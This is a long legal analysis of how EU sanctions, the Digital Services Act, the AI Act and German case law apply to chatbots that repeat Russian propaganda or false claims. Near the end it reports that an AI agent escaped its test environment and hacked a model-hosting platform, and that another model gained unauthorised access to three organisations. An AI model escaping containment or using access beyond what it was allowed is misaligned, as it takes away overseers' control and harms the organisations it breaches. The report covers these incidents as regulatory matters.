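On 15 July 2025, the Council sanctioned the Foundation to Battle Injustice, partly for amplifying Storm-1516's stories, and Tigerweb, the company that runs the Pravda network. *Russian hybrid threats* (EEAS, 2025), the EU diplomatic service's announcement, also names Tigerweb's owner, Yevgeny Shevchenko. The asset freeze mainly concerns money and doesn't expressly forbid anyone to repeat what the network publishes.

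The European Commission's guidance on the media sanctions, *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), narrows that gap. In the Commission's view, making a listed person's content available, even free of charge, can itself provide an economic resource, because visibility brings advertising income and sales. The guidance discusses a different freeze, under Regulation 269/2014, but the 2024 regulation defines economic resources in the same way. The argument fits a pop singer or a commercial broadcaster, but it is strained for a fake human-rights group that wants people to believe a story and has little to sell.

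On this reading, two answers Le Chat gave in April 2026 differ legally. Its false report of typhus on the *Charles de Gaulle* cited a Pravda page, so the freeze on Tigerweb might apply. Its answer about the plane cited EUInfo, whose domain was registered one day after the date of the March 2026 version of the list.

Since May 2025 the 2024 regulation has also contained a broadcasting ban, Article 1c, worded almost identically to Article 2f. In the March 2026 version, the annex for that ban listed no names. Adding the Pravda network to that annex would provide a much clearer basis for action than the theory about economic resources.

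### Why sanctioned content is illegal content

The DSA defines illegal content as information that breaches EU or national law "in itself or in relation to an activity". An accurate weather forecast from RT meets the second part of this definition because distributing it in the EU is unlawful, even though the forecast itself is not. Science Feedback's *Sanctioned but Thriving* (2024) likewise treats hosting or broadcasting listed outlets' content for EU audiences, including on social media, as illegal.

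Companies have much less discretion over illegal content than over lawful falsehoods. National authorities can order an online intermediary to act against a specific item of illegal content, and a host that knowingly leaves such content up can lose its protection from liability. Designated services must also assess the spread of illegal content as a separate risk. OpenAI can choose how to handle a doubtful story from a site that isn't under sanctions, but it can't decide that distributing some RT content is reasonable.

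These procedures work better for social media posts than for chatbot answers. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so there is no stored item to take down, and an authority would have to order the provider to stop using a source. Even on social networks, the procedures often fail. For Science Feedback's *Flagged and Ignored*, researchers reported sanctioned content to X, which removed one post and replied that the others broke no EU law. Seven of the replies arrived within two minutes, which suggests that software reviewed the reports.

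### The Reporters Without Borders test

Reporters Without Borders (RSF) tested six chatbots in June and August 2026 by asking them for news from RT, Sputnik and other sanctioned outlets. It published the results on 2 September.

| Chatbot | Response to the requests |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Claude, Grok | Gave full press reviews with headlines, links and quotations |
| Gemini, Vibe (the new name of Le Chat) | Resisted at first, then complied after repeated requests |
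| Meta AI | Refused |

The three chatbots that complied with the requests didn't always mention the sanctions, according to Blick's *ChatGPT et d'autres IA ignorent les sanctions contre Moscou* (2026), an AFP report. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) adds that some did so after opening web pages that stated the outlets were under sanctions. RSF took Meta AI's refusal as proof that a chatbot can comply with the sanctions. OpenAI replied that it took the findings seriously and would look more closely at RSF's evidence.

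The test shows how chatbots respond to users who want RT, but not how often RT turns up for other users, which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) audit came closer to measuring. There is some evidence that people follow the links. According to Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026), Insight News Media found that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites, including RT and Sputnik, in the last quarter of 2025. Visits from outside the EU may also matter for an EU-based company such as Mistral, because the Commission's guidance applies the ban to EU operators that help broadcast to a third country.

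RSF asked the Commission to investigate whether OpenAI was breaching its duty to prevent systemic disinformation risks, and to start infringement proceedings over the other chatbots. But OpenAI doesn't have to meet that duty until January 2027, whereas the sanctions already applied during the tests. Later in September, RSF's head of technology asked the EU to treat conversational AI as "high risk" (Euronews, *RSF denuncia que la IA elude las sanciones a medios rusos*, 2026). Under the AI Act, that classification imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight but doesn't ban particular sources.

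### Is a chatbot's answer a broadcast?

The argument that the ban covers chatbots needs several steps, and they are not equally secure.

The sanctions bind a provider only if it is an "operator". The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court* (2026) of 2 July made this fairly easy to establish. German prosecutors had accused three people of posting RT videos on a blog on four occasions in 2023. The site was free to read and funded by donations of about €60,000 over 16 months. The court held that an operator is anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making the content available to the public, whether or not they earn money from it and however little they post. A company that runs a public chatbot fits that description, and so does the newspaper publisher in case B. The publisher's model supplier fits less clearly, though it might still "enable" a broadcast if its own search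 tool supplied the RT page.

The answer must also involve broadcasting, or at least help with it. The Commission reads "broadcast" as distributing any type of content to an audience by any means, including short extracts and news items, although the word's normal meaning hardly covers a chatbot's private reply to one person. It also applies the ban to search engines and social media. A chatbot that links to RT does much the same as a search engine, which also answers one person at a time and only points to the page. This is the strongest part of the case against chatbots, particularly ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated as a search engine.

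Finally, the answer must contain or lead to "content by" a listed outlet. A long quotation clearly does. A summary in the chatbot's own words is a harder case, because the outlet doesn't own its claims. If RT and Reuters report the same summit, a sentence about the summit isn't RT's content. But if a user asks for today's news from RT and gets ten paraphrased articles, the user has received RT's output in different words, and treating that as lawful would make the ban easy to avoid.

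| What the chatbot does with an RT article | Likely position under Article 2f |
|---|---|
| Links to it | Probably a breach, as for a search engine |
| Reproduces it on request | Probably a breach |
| Quotes a line while examining the claim | Probably lawful, if the reasoning on journalism extends to chatbots |
| Paraphrases it | Unsettled, but riskier when the user asked for RT's news |
| Repeats a claim learned in training, with no reference to RT | Probably outside the ban |

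A court could decide the fourth row either way. The judgment on the German blog favours a broad reading, because the judges rejected an interpretation that would have deprived the ban of its effect. They also held that the Commission's guidance isn't binding. The guidance in that case was too narrow, but a chatbot provider could rely on the same holding to challenge a passage it considers too broad. In Germany a breach can be punished by three months to five years in prison, and by at least a year for someone acting professionally. Criminal courts are rightly reluctant to read a word that broadly when a defendant could not have foreseen it.

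Providers could also plead ignorance, since Article 10 of Regulation 833/2014 protects people who didn't know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaching the sanctions. That is harder to argue after RSF's findings, especially where the chatbot had opened a page about the sanctions. Or they could argue that nobody can require a company to monitor everything its service transmits. The Commission rejects this defence in its guidance, saying that operators can't use other EU legislation, such as the e-commerce rule against general monitoring, to escape the ban.

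### Journalism and research

Article 2f contains no exception for journalists, but the Commission accepts that media may use extracts from listed outlets to show objectively what those outlets are telling people. Media must not use the extracts to get around the sanctions.

A chatbot could reasonably rely on the same idea. If a user asks what RT claimed about the killings in Bucha, an answer that quotes one sentence and sets out the evidence against it serves the purpose of the ban better than a refusal. The press reviews in RSF's test look different because they passed on the outlets' news, sometimes without mentioning the sanctions. But the guidance refers to media reporting in good faith, and a chatbot has no editor who decides to quote RT for a particular reason, so the provider would have to build that judgement into the product.

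Researchers have less to rely on. The preamble to the 2022 regulation allows the listed outlets to carry out research and interviews, but that protects the outlets' staff, not academics who study their articles. The preamble also preserves the duty to respect fundamental rights, including the freedom to receive information, so a court could well protect genuine research. But a provider can't easily tell researchers from other users who ask for RT articles, and Meta AI's blanket refusal would stop both.

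### Copies and mirror sites

Legally, a copy of an RT article is still RT's content, wherever it appears. The Commission also applies the ban to new domains that a listed outlet controls in substance, or that someone uses to get round the ban. The practical difficulty for a provider is recognising the copy. Regulators in Lithuania, Austria, Estonia and Denmark publish lists of domains, which the Commission describes as indicative, not exhaustive.

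Chatbots have already cited copies of sanctioned material. In the ISD audit, ChatGPT cited, in three languages, an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reprinted, while Grok cited X posts by people who work for RT (The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*). Channel 24, a Ukrainian news outlet, describes an investigation that found over 500 cases of legal websites in ten EU countries carrying material directly from Russian state media. The German Marshall Fund's *Catch Me If EU Can* documents many Telegram accounts that copy all or part of RT's and Sputnik's official channels. The Pravda network does the same on a much larger scale, and DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) treats it as a way for banned material to stay in circulation.

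A provider could compare retrieved pages with the listed outlets' own articles and exclude any that match. A simple comparison would catch word-for-word copies but miss translated or lightly rewritten ones. It would also miss Storm-1516's stories, which appear on sites with no visible link to a listed outlet.

Even the original sites are often easy to reach. *Holding the line* (2025), ISD's audit of the ban, found the outlets largely still active and accessible across the member states three years after the first restrictions. A chatbot's link is therefore often not the only way to reach RT.

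### Who enforces the ban

The Commission writes the guidance, but member states enforce the sanctions, set the penalties and choose their own authorities. For the asset freezes, the 2024 regulation refers people to the foreign ministry in Ireland, the economics ministry in Germany and the financial intelligence unit in Latvia.

The press coverage of RSF's test mentions no authority that has acted against a chatbot under the sanctions. German prosecutors took three people to court over four sets of postings on a blog. A similar case against a chatbot provider could settle the meaning of "broadcast", because the national court could refer the question to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice took 17 months to answer the Saarbrücken court's question about the blog.

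## Who answers for a false statement, the model provider or the company that deploys it?

Courts in Hamburg and Munich have each held a company responsible for an AI-written false statement it showed to the public. In both cases the company had also developed the AI, so neither ruling settles who is responsible when, for example, a newspaper runs a chatbot on another company's model. The AI Act doesn't settle this either. It puts most of the paperwork on the model provider and very little on the company that deploys an ordinary chatbot, and it gives the person the false statement is about no claim against either.

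Regulatory duties, civil liability and liability exemptions are separate legal issues. A company owes regulatory duties, such as OpenAI's duty to assess risks under the DSA, to public authorities. A breach can lead to a fine, but not to a payment to Merz. Civil liability is what a company owes to someone it has injured, and it comes mostly from national law. A liability exemption is a defence against a civil claim. A company without one isn't automatically liable, because the claimant still needs a valid claim. A company can therefore comply with its regulatory duties and still be liable to Merz, or breach them without anyone being able to sue.

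### When adapting a model makes a company its provider

The publisher in case B uses its supplier's model unchanged, so the supplier remains the model provider. The small firm in case C has trained an open-weight model further, and the AI Act doesn't specify when that makes the firm a provider too. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) considers the firm a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

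Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10^23 operations, by the estimate used earlier. The threshold is a third of that, about 2.4 × 10^23, which the firm would reach only by training the model on another 5 trillion tokens. Training it on 10 billion tokens, already a large collection for a small firm, would take about 5 × 10^20 operations, or one five-hundredth of the threshold.

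If a firm doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the fixed threshold is a third of 10^23 operations for most models and a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk. The firm in case C would be far below both.

The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the computing-power test and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The test is a reasonable way to spare small firms from duties designed for large developers, but computing power is a poor guide to which claims a model will repeat. Training on a few thousand articles from the Pravda network could change how a small model answers questions about Ukraine while using a tiny fraction of the threshold computing power.

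A firm that passes the threshold has duties only for its modification. It must document what it changed, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data it added, which might reveal that it had scraped propaganda sites. If the original model carried systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the firm takes on the heavier duties that come with that risk.

A company can also become a model provider without training anything. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU from the places where others may distribute or use its model, and a firm still builds a product on that model and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats the firm as the provider of the whole model. A small firm that overlooks such an exclusion in a licence could take on the duties of a large AI developer.

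### What the supplier must tell its customers

Article 53(1)(b) requires a model provider to give information to companies that build systems on its model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must offer this information without waiting to be asked. The information covers the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its architecture and formats, the tools and instructions needed to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data.

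None of these items measures how often the model repeats planted stories. The documentation must enable customers to understand the model's limitations, so a supplier whose own tests show that the model relies on claims found on only one website should arguably disclose this. But the publisher in case B must test its finished chatbot to find out how it handles the plane story, because the web search isn't part of the model.

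The firm in case C may receive none of this documentation because of the exemption for open-source models.

### Why deployers have almost no duty of accuracy

The AI Act requires accuracy only of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess people's credit or are intended to influence how people vote. A newspaper's chatbot is intended to answer readers' questions, so it is not high-risk even if a wrong answer changes someone's vote.

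Under the AI Act, most chatbots face only the labelling rules and the ban on certain manipulative practices. A press office that copies a false claim about Merz from a chatbot into an internal briefing breaks no accuracy rule in the Act.

Nobody has a duty under the AI Act to make an ordinary chatbot's answers correct. Legislators had a good reason for this, since a general duty of accuracy would expose every hotel and town hall with a chatbot to fines for ordinary mistakes.

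The Act also does not help the person the answer is about. The Munich court looked for a basis for a claim and found that the Act offers only a complaint to a supervisory authority, in addition to any remedies national law already provides.

### Hamburg: Campact against xAI

On 6 August 2025, Grok's account on X replied to a German user with a list of organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association that, according to Grok, got a large share of its money from the federal budget. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

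The Hamburg regional court, LG Hamburg (2025), granted an interim order on 23 September that forbids xAI to repeat the claim, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. It held that xAI, as operator of the account, had adopted Grok's statements as its own by presenting them there, even though software had written them. The court noted that Grok describes its statements as based on facts, so users are likely to give them particular weight.

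xAI is an American company, but Campact could sue at home. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that the court relied on the post's clear connection with Germany, since it was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association. It did not rely on the fact that people in Germany can use X.

The order is a weak precedent because its reasoning takes up barely a page, it doesn't discuss the DSA, and xAI submitted nothing in its defence although it had the opportunity.

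### Munich: two publishers against Google

Google did defend itself in the next case. In January 2026, people who searched for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested adding, saw an AI Overview that began with "Yes". It accused the publisher of luring customers into subscriptions they didn't know about and changing names to avoid being identified. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning about other businesses, which didn't mention the publisher.

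On 28 May 2026 the Munich I Regional Court (LG München I, 2026) ordered Google to stop making most of these claims about the publisher and one of its subsidiaries, and held Google directly liable for the Overview as its own content. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual, because German courts have long treated search engines as intermediaries that must act only after someone reports an obvious violation.

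PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* summarizes the three reasons for departing from that approach. The Overview used its own words and structure, and it made claims that appeared in none of its sources. The publisher would also have had no remedy if Google were not responsible, because the websites the Overview drew on had never made the accusation.

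Google replied that users can check the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court compared this to a newspaper's front page, where a false headline can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it. It added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every source. Courts protect search links because people need them to find anything on the internet, but people can manage without the Overview.

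The ruling is provisional. Google said it would appeal, as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle.

### Would the Munich reasoning cover a planted story?

Le Chat's answer about Merz's plane repeated what EUInfo had published, whereas the Overview in the Munich case combined unrelated sources into an accusation that nobody had made. The argument about claims found in no source therefore does not apply to Le Chat's answer. The argument about the missing remedy is weaker, because Merz could in principle sue the people behind EUInfo. In practice they are anonymous, so he would be no better off than the publisher in the Munich case.

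The remaining argument still applies, since Le Chat confirmed the purchase in its own words. LG München I used the same reasoning for some accusations that may have come from customer reviews. The court held that Google had adopted them by turning them into its own statements, which none of the reviews contained in that form. A chatbot's answer "Yes, Merz bought the plane" is in much the same position. The answer would be easier to defend if it said that a new website makes this claim and that no other outlet confirms it.

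Merz would also have some procedural advantages. An injunction of this kind doesn't require proof of fault. When a factual claim seriously damages someone's reputation, the company that made it must show that it is true, so the Munich publisher didn't have to prove that it answers its telephone. The Overview had also linked the claimants to a debt collector. The court did not consider this damaging enough to shift the burden of proof, and the claimants lost on that point because they had offered no evidence against it.

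Free expression was a weak defence too. The court accepted that Google can rely on it, but gave it less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion, so it didn't express any person's conviction.

But an injunction forbids only particular statements about a particular claimant, so Google could comply with the order while its Overviews spread a different falsehood about someone else. Courts are also slow by the standards of an election campaign. The Hamburg order came seven weeks after Grok's post, and the Munich judgment came four months after the first Overview.

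### Does the hosting exemption cover a chatbot's answer?

Under Article 6 of the DSA, a hosting service isn't liable for information "provided by a recipient of the service", meaning a user, if it doesn't know that the information is illegal and removes it promptly once it does. If someone posts on X that Merz embezzled public money, X can rely on this exemption until it learns of the post. If ChatGPT writes the same sentence, OpenAI can rely on the exemption only if the sentence counts as information provided by a user.

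One objection to applying the exemption is that the user provided only a question. The Munich court refused Google the exemption because the Overview was Google's own content.

The case for the exemption is stronger when the user supplies the claim. If a propagandist pastes the EUInfo article into a chatbot and asks it to shorten the text, most of the substance comes from the user. Lorente and Gardhouse cite the legal scholar Beatriz Botero Arcila, who compares ChatGPT's storage of queries to Google's advertising service AdWords, which EU law can treat as a host. But advertisers write their own advertisements, so the comparison fits users' queries better than the model's answers.

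A provider's alternative argument, that EUInfo is the recipient and the chatbot merely passes on its article, is weak. The exemption protects storage at the recipient's request, and EUInfo never asked Mistral to store anything.

In Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), Bassini and Andrea Palumbo acknowledge that chatbots don't fit the category neatly, but see practical reasons to extend the exemption to them. Chatbot companies would take on the DSA's duties to manage risk and, in exchange, would be liable for an illegal output only if they failed to act on a report of it. Otherwise they could face strict liability for text that nobody can fully predict, which would particularly burden small and medium-sized companies. This is a sensible proposal for legislators but a weak interpretation of the current text, because "provided by a recipient" would have to include sentences that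 no recipient wrote.

The Munich court left open whether a company should have to check an AI statement only after someone complains about it. It didn't need to decide, because the publishers had complained on 2 February and Google had not corrected the problem. Such a compromise would give chatbot companies much of what the exemption offers, but they would have to examine every complaint, not only those about obvious violations.

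Until a higher court decides, a company may have duties under the DSA without being protected by its liability exemption. Google Search is a designated service, yet Google could not use the exemption for its AI Overviews. OpenAI may soon be in the same position with ChatGPT.

The exemption also matters less for disinformation than commentators suggest. It protects companies only from liability for illegal content, and a company that repeats a lawful falsehood, such as the typhus story, doesn't need that protection.

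### Personal data and the *Russmedia* judgment

A person named in a false answer can also rely on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected. They can complain to a national authority for free and claim compensation in court.

The Vienna privacy group noyb has brought complaints of this kind against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained that ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI had said it could not correct the error. In March 2025 it complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely said had murdered two of his children. A false claim is hardest to correct when the model learned it in training, as in case C, because filtering the output may only hide it.

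The *Russmedia* judgment of 2 December 2025 strengthens this route. An unknown person had placed an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace site, using a woman's photographs and telephone number and falsely presenting her as offering sexual services. The site removed it within an hour of her request, but copies remained elsewhere. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the site's operator was responsible for the personal data in the advertisement, should have checked such sensitive data before publication, and could not use the hosting exemption to avoid these obligations (*Data protection*, 2025).

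Lawyers disagree about how far the Russmedia ruling extends. Verfassungsblog (2025) describes a broad and a narrow reading, and Keller (2026), in *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia's Reach in European Courts*, collects arguments that other platforms could use against the new obligations. The court applied the old e-Commerce Directive, which expressly excluded data protection from its scope, whereas the DSA states only that it is "without prejudice" to data protection law. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, thinks it unclear whether the new wording changes the result. Linklaters, in *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms?*, expects courts to treat the DSA the same way.

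Under the judgment, OpenAI probably could not use the exemption against Merz's data protection claim, even if a court accepted that users "provide" ChatGPT's answers. The marketplace was responsible partly because it used its customers' advertisements for its own commercial purposes. A company that generates the text itself has more influence over the data than the marketplace did.

The duty to check before publication would cover only some planted stories because it applies only to sensitive data, such as information about someone's health or sex life. Woods notes that such information counts as sensitive even if it is false. A made-up story about a presidential candidate's illness would be covered, but one about a plane would not.

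Data protection law protects only living individuals. The Munich court ruled it out in one sentence because both claimants were companies, and Campact could not have relied on it either.

### Stories without a victim

Only someone whom the falsehood concerns can bring any of these claims. Both Munich claimants could sue because the Overview had named them. Merz could sue over the plane, although a chancellor may prefer not to give the story more publicity. The story of a typhus outbreak on the *Charles de Gaulle* names no one. Readers who believed it have lost no money and suffered no injury, and a voter who changed their vote because of an invented shortage or a fake opinion poll has no claim against anyone.

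Influence operations can partly control this. An operator who wants a story to last in chatbots' answers can write about a ministry, a migrant group or "the West" instead of naming people.

### Why the new liability rules don't help

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to win claims over harm caused by AI. It would have let courts presume a link between a company's fault and the AI's output, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters little for planted stories, because the directive would only have helped people prove claims they already had under national law, and voters have no such claim for being deceived.

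The new Product Liability Directive did become law, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly includes software. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, apart from the defective product itself and property used only for work
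- destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use professionally

The directive does not recognise political deception as damage, for example when a reader wrongly believes that Merz spent $550 million on a plane.

Planted health stories are a harder case, since someone who believes a false claim about a medicine may become ill. The preamble to the directive excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. The Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old rules in 2021, after an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company would cite that case. The injured user would answer that a program that relies on a day-old website for medical advice is defective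 software, whether or not the advice itself counts as a product. No court has decided this question under the new directive.

If the user's argument succeeded, both companies in case B could be liable: the publisher for the chatbot, and its supplier for a defective component. In case C, the directive exempts free open-source software that its developers supply outside commercial activity, so the injured person would have to seek compensation from the firm that sold the assistant.

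### What contracts and usage policies can shift

A contract can determine who ultimately pays, but it can't take away a third party's claim or transfer a regulatory duty. Merz never agreed to the supplier's terms, and the AI Office will not accept a customer's promise in place of the provider's own documentation. The Product Liability Directive also bars companies from using a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person.

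In case B, how the two companies share the loss depends heavily on their contract. AI suppliers' standard terms commonly make the customer responsible for checking the output and cap what the supplier has to pay. Suppose the publisher pays €500 a month, the cap is one year's fees, and a lawsuit over the plane story costs the publisher €40,000. Even if the supplier's model was at fault, the publisher would recover at most €6,000. A larger customer could negotiate for test results on planted stories, a duty to block reported sites quickly, or a higher cap.

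A model provider can set usage policies that forbid customers to use the model for political deception, and close the accounts of those who do. Such policies would not have stopped the people behind EUInfo, who did not need an account.

### The four deployments compared

The first table lists each company's main duties for its chatbot. The entries for case D apply if the social network is a designated service and runs the assistant itself.

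| Deployment | AI Act, model | AI Act, system | DSA | Sanctions on Russian media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ChatGPT | OpenAI: documentation, copyright policy, training summary; systemic-risk duties for its most advanced models | OpenAI: AI notice and marking | OpenAI: general duties now, strictest duties by January 2027 | OpenAI |
| B: publisher's chatbot | Supplier: the same duties as OpenAI, depending on the model | Publisher: AI notice and marking | Publisher: at most general duties | Publisher; possibly the supplier, if its search tool provides the banned page |
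| C: small firm's assistant | Original developer; the firm only if it passes the compute test or the developer excluded the EU | Firm: AI notice and marking | Firm: at most a host's duties for stored chats | Firm, though probably not for claims learned in training |
| D: assistant in a social network | Whichever company developed the model | Network: AI notice and marking | Network: strictest duties, including for the assistant | Network |

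The second table shows whom Merz could sue over the plane story. The entries for A and D follow the German rulings fairly closely. Those for B and C are inferences from the Hamburg court's test of who presents the statement as its own, and from a German rule that someone who knowingly contributes to a violation and could lawfully prevent it may also have to stop it.

| Deployment | Whom Merz could sue | What contracts and policies shift |
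|---|---|---|
| A: ChatGPT | OpenAI | Terms can tell users to check answers, but they don't bind Merz |
| B: publisher's chatbot | The publisher; the supplier probably only after a complaint | Checking usually falls to the publisher, and a cap limits what it recovers from the supplier |
| C: small firm's assistant | The firm; the original developer is a remote target | Open licences usually exclude any warranty, so the firm bears the cost |
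| D: assistant in a social network | The company that runs the assistant; the network as host if it ignores a notice about users' reposts | If the network buys in the model, much the same as B; its own rules let it remove reposts |

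## Who can enforce these duties, and where does enforcement fall short?

The European Commission holds most enforcement powers over chatbots. It supervises designated services under the DSA, every general-purpose model under the AI Act and, since July 2026, most chatbots made by the developer of the underlying model. It has questioned companies about false AI answers, but no regulator has publicly announced proceedings over a chatbot repeating a planted story. This is partly because the powers are new, and ChatGPT's strictest duties start only in January 2027. Even vigorous enforcement would leave several gaps.

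### Who supervises what

Only the Commission can enforce the DSA's strictest duties. It can demand documents, inspect offices, order interim measures in urgent cases, make a company's promises binding, and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Each member state also has a digital services coordinator, which supervises the other online intermediaries established there. Ireland's is Coimisiún na Meán, and France's is Arcom, the media regulator, which would be responsible for Mistral's chatbot.

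The Commission acts through the AI Office when it enforces the AI Act's duties for model providers. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that increase in severity. Suppose the AI Office doubts that a company has properly tested a new model for harmful manipulation:

- Under Article 91 it can demand the test results and other documents.
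- Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself if the documents aren't enough. It can appoint independent experts and require access through an API or to the source code.
- Under Article 93 it can require the company to comply or add safeguards and, in the most extreme case, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Before using either of the last two powers, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can also be fined for ignoring a request.

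The AI Office can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert about a model. An alert can lead to information requests, an evaluation, or the Commission placing the model in the upper tier, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

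National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the 2026 amendments moved supervision of many chatbots to the AI Office. The original Act already let the AI Office supervise a chatbot if its provider had also developed the model. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made that power exclusive and extended it to cases where two companies in the same group developed the chatbot and the model. It also gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of AI systems that are part of a designated service. These changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

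The AI Office has exclusive power over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. The AI Office therefore supervises OpenAI, but national authorities supervise newspapers that publish unlabelled text from ChatGPT.

| Chatbot | AI Act, model | AI Act, system | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ChatGPT | AI Office | AI Office | Commission |
| B: publisher's chatbot | AI Office | National authority | National coordinator, if the DSA applies |
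| C: small firm's assistant | AI Office | National authority | National coordinator, if the DSA applies |
| D: assistant in a designated social network | AI Office | AI Office | Commission |
| Mistral's chatbot | AI Office | AI Office | French coordinator |

A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €600 million under the DSA and €300 million under the AI Act. The AI Office could also impose periodic penalties of about €1.4 million a day if the company defied an order about its chatbot. For small and medium-sized companies that break the rules on AI systems, the cap is the lower of the percentage of turnover and the fixed amount. If the firm in case C has a turnover of €2 million, it could be fined at most €60,000 for failing to mark its answers.

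### What would happen to a complaint

Suppose a reader in Lyon asks Mistral's chatbot about Merz's plane, gets the false answer and wants a regulator to act. The AI Office is responsible under the AI Act because Mistral developed both the chatbot and its model. The office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

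The AI Office could check whether Mistral marks the chatbot's answers as AI-generated. It couldn't fine Mistral for giving a false answer, and a repeated story probably isn't a systemic risk. Arcom could check compliance with the DSA's general duties, but none of them requires accuracy. Sanctions authorities could act only if EUInfo was on a sanctions list. Merz could sue, but the reader couldn't. The authorities could all do their work properly and still find no breach.

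A similar complaint about ChatGPT would be more useful after January 2027. The national coordinator could pass it to the Commission, which could treat it as evidence about the quality of OpenAI's risk assessment.

### The record so far

| Date | Action | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Commission questions eight designated services under the DSA | Generative AI and elections, including false answers |
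| May 2024 | Commission orders Microsoft to hand over missing information | Bing's AI features |
| December 2025 | Commission fines X €120 million under the DSA | Verification badges, advertising archive, researchers' access to data |
| January 2026 | Commission opens DSA proceedings against X over Grok | Mainly sexualised images |
| August 2026 | AI Office sends its first formal requests to model providers | Security, outside evaluation, monitoring of use, copyright |
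| October 2026 | AI Office questions OpenAI and Anthropic | Agents that hacked other organisations |

The 2024 requests remain the closest any of these actions has come to chatbot disinformation, but no public proceedings over false answers followed.

The Commission fined X almost two years after opening proceedings in December 2023. It found that X's paid verification badges deceived users and that X had not given the public or researchers enough access to data. It left open the part of the case closest to disinformation, on X's measures against information manipulation. The findings on data access could still help researchers who want company data on chatbots.

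Christoph argues that early DSA proceedings were useful even though none led to a fine in the first year, because companies learned that the Commission would use its powers. The Commission has sometimes moved quickly. In December 2024, less than four weeks after the first round of Romania's presidential election, it opened proceedings against TikTok over the platform's handling of election risks.

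The AI Office prefers to start informally. The European Commission's help-site answer *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where these aren't sufficient. Such talks make sense while there is no agreement on what makes a good test for manipulation, and they can produce changes faster than a lawsuit. But they leave no public record, so outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office has ever asked OpenAI about its missing manipulation tiers.

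The first formal requests went out on 24 August 2026. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that they covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, and how companies monitor the use of released models. She didn't name the companies. Monitoring has some bearing on influence operations, since OpenAI used it to find the China-based accounts it banned.

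More than 30 companies received separate requests about copyright. Some of them hadn't published their training-data summaries, which researchers could search for Pravda sites.

The October requests drew much more attention. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the AI Office then asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment.

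*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could follow in December 2026 or January 2027. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) questions whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing, since the Act exempts research. That question wouldn't affect a case about planted stories, because those stories appear in products already on the market.

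On 23 November the Scientific Panel discussed the scope of its first work on several risks, including harmful manipulation, which is one sign that the AI Office may turn to the subject. That work could help settle how to test for a tailored propaganda campaign, but it needn't cover repeated stories.

### Chatbots with fewer than 45 million users

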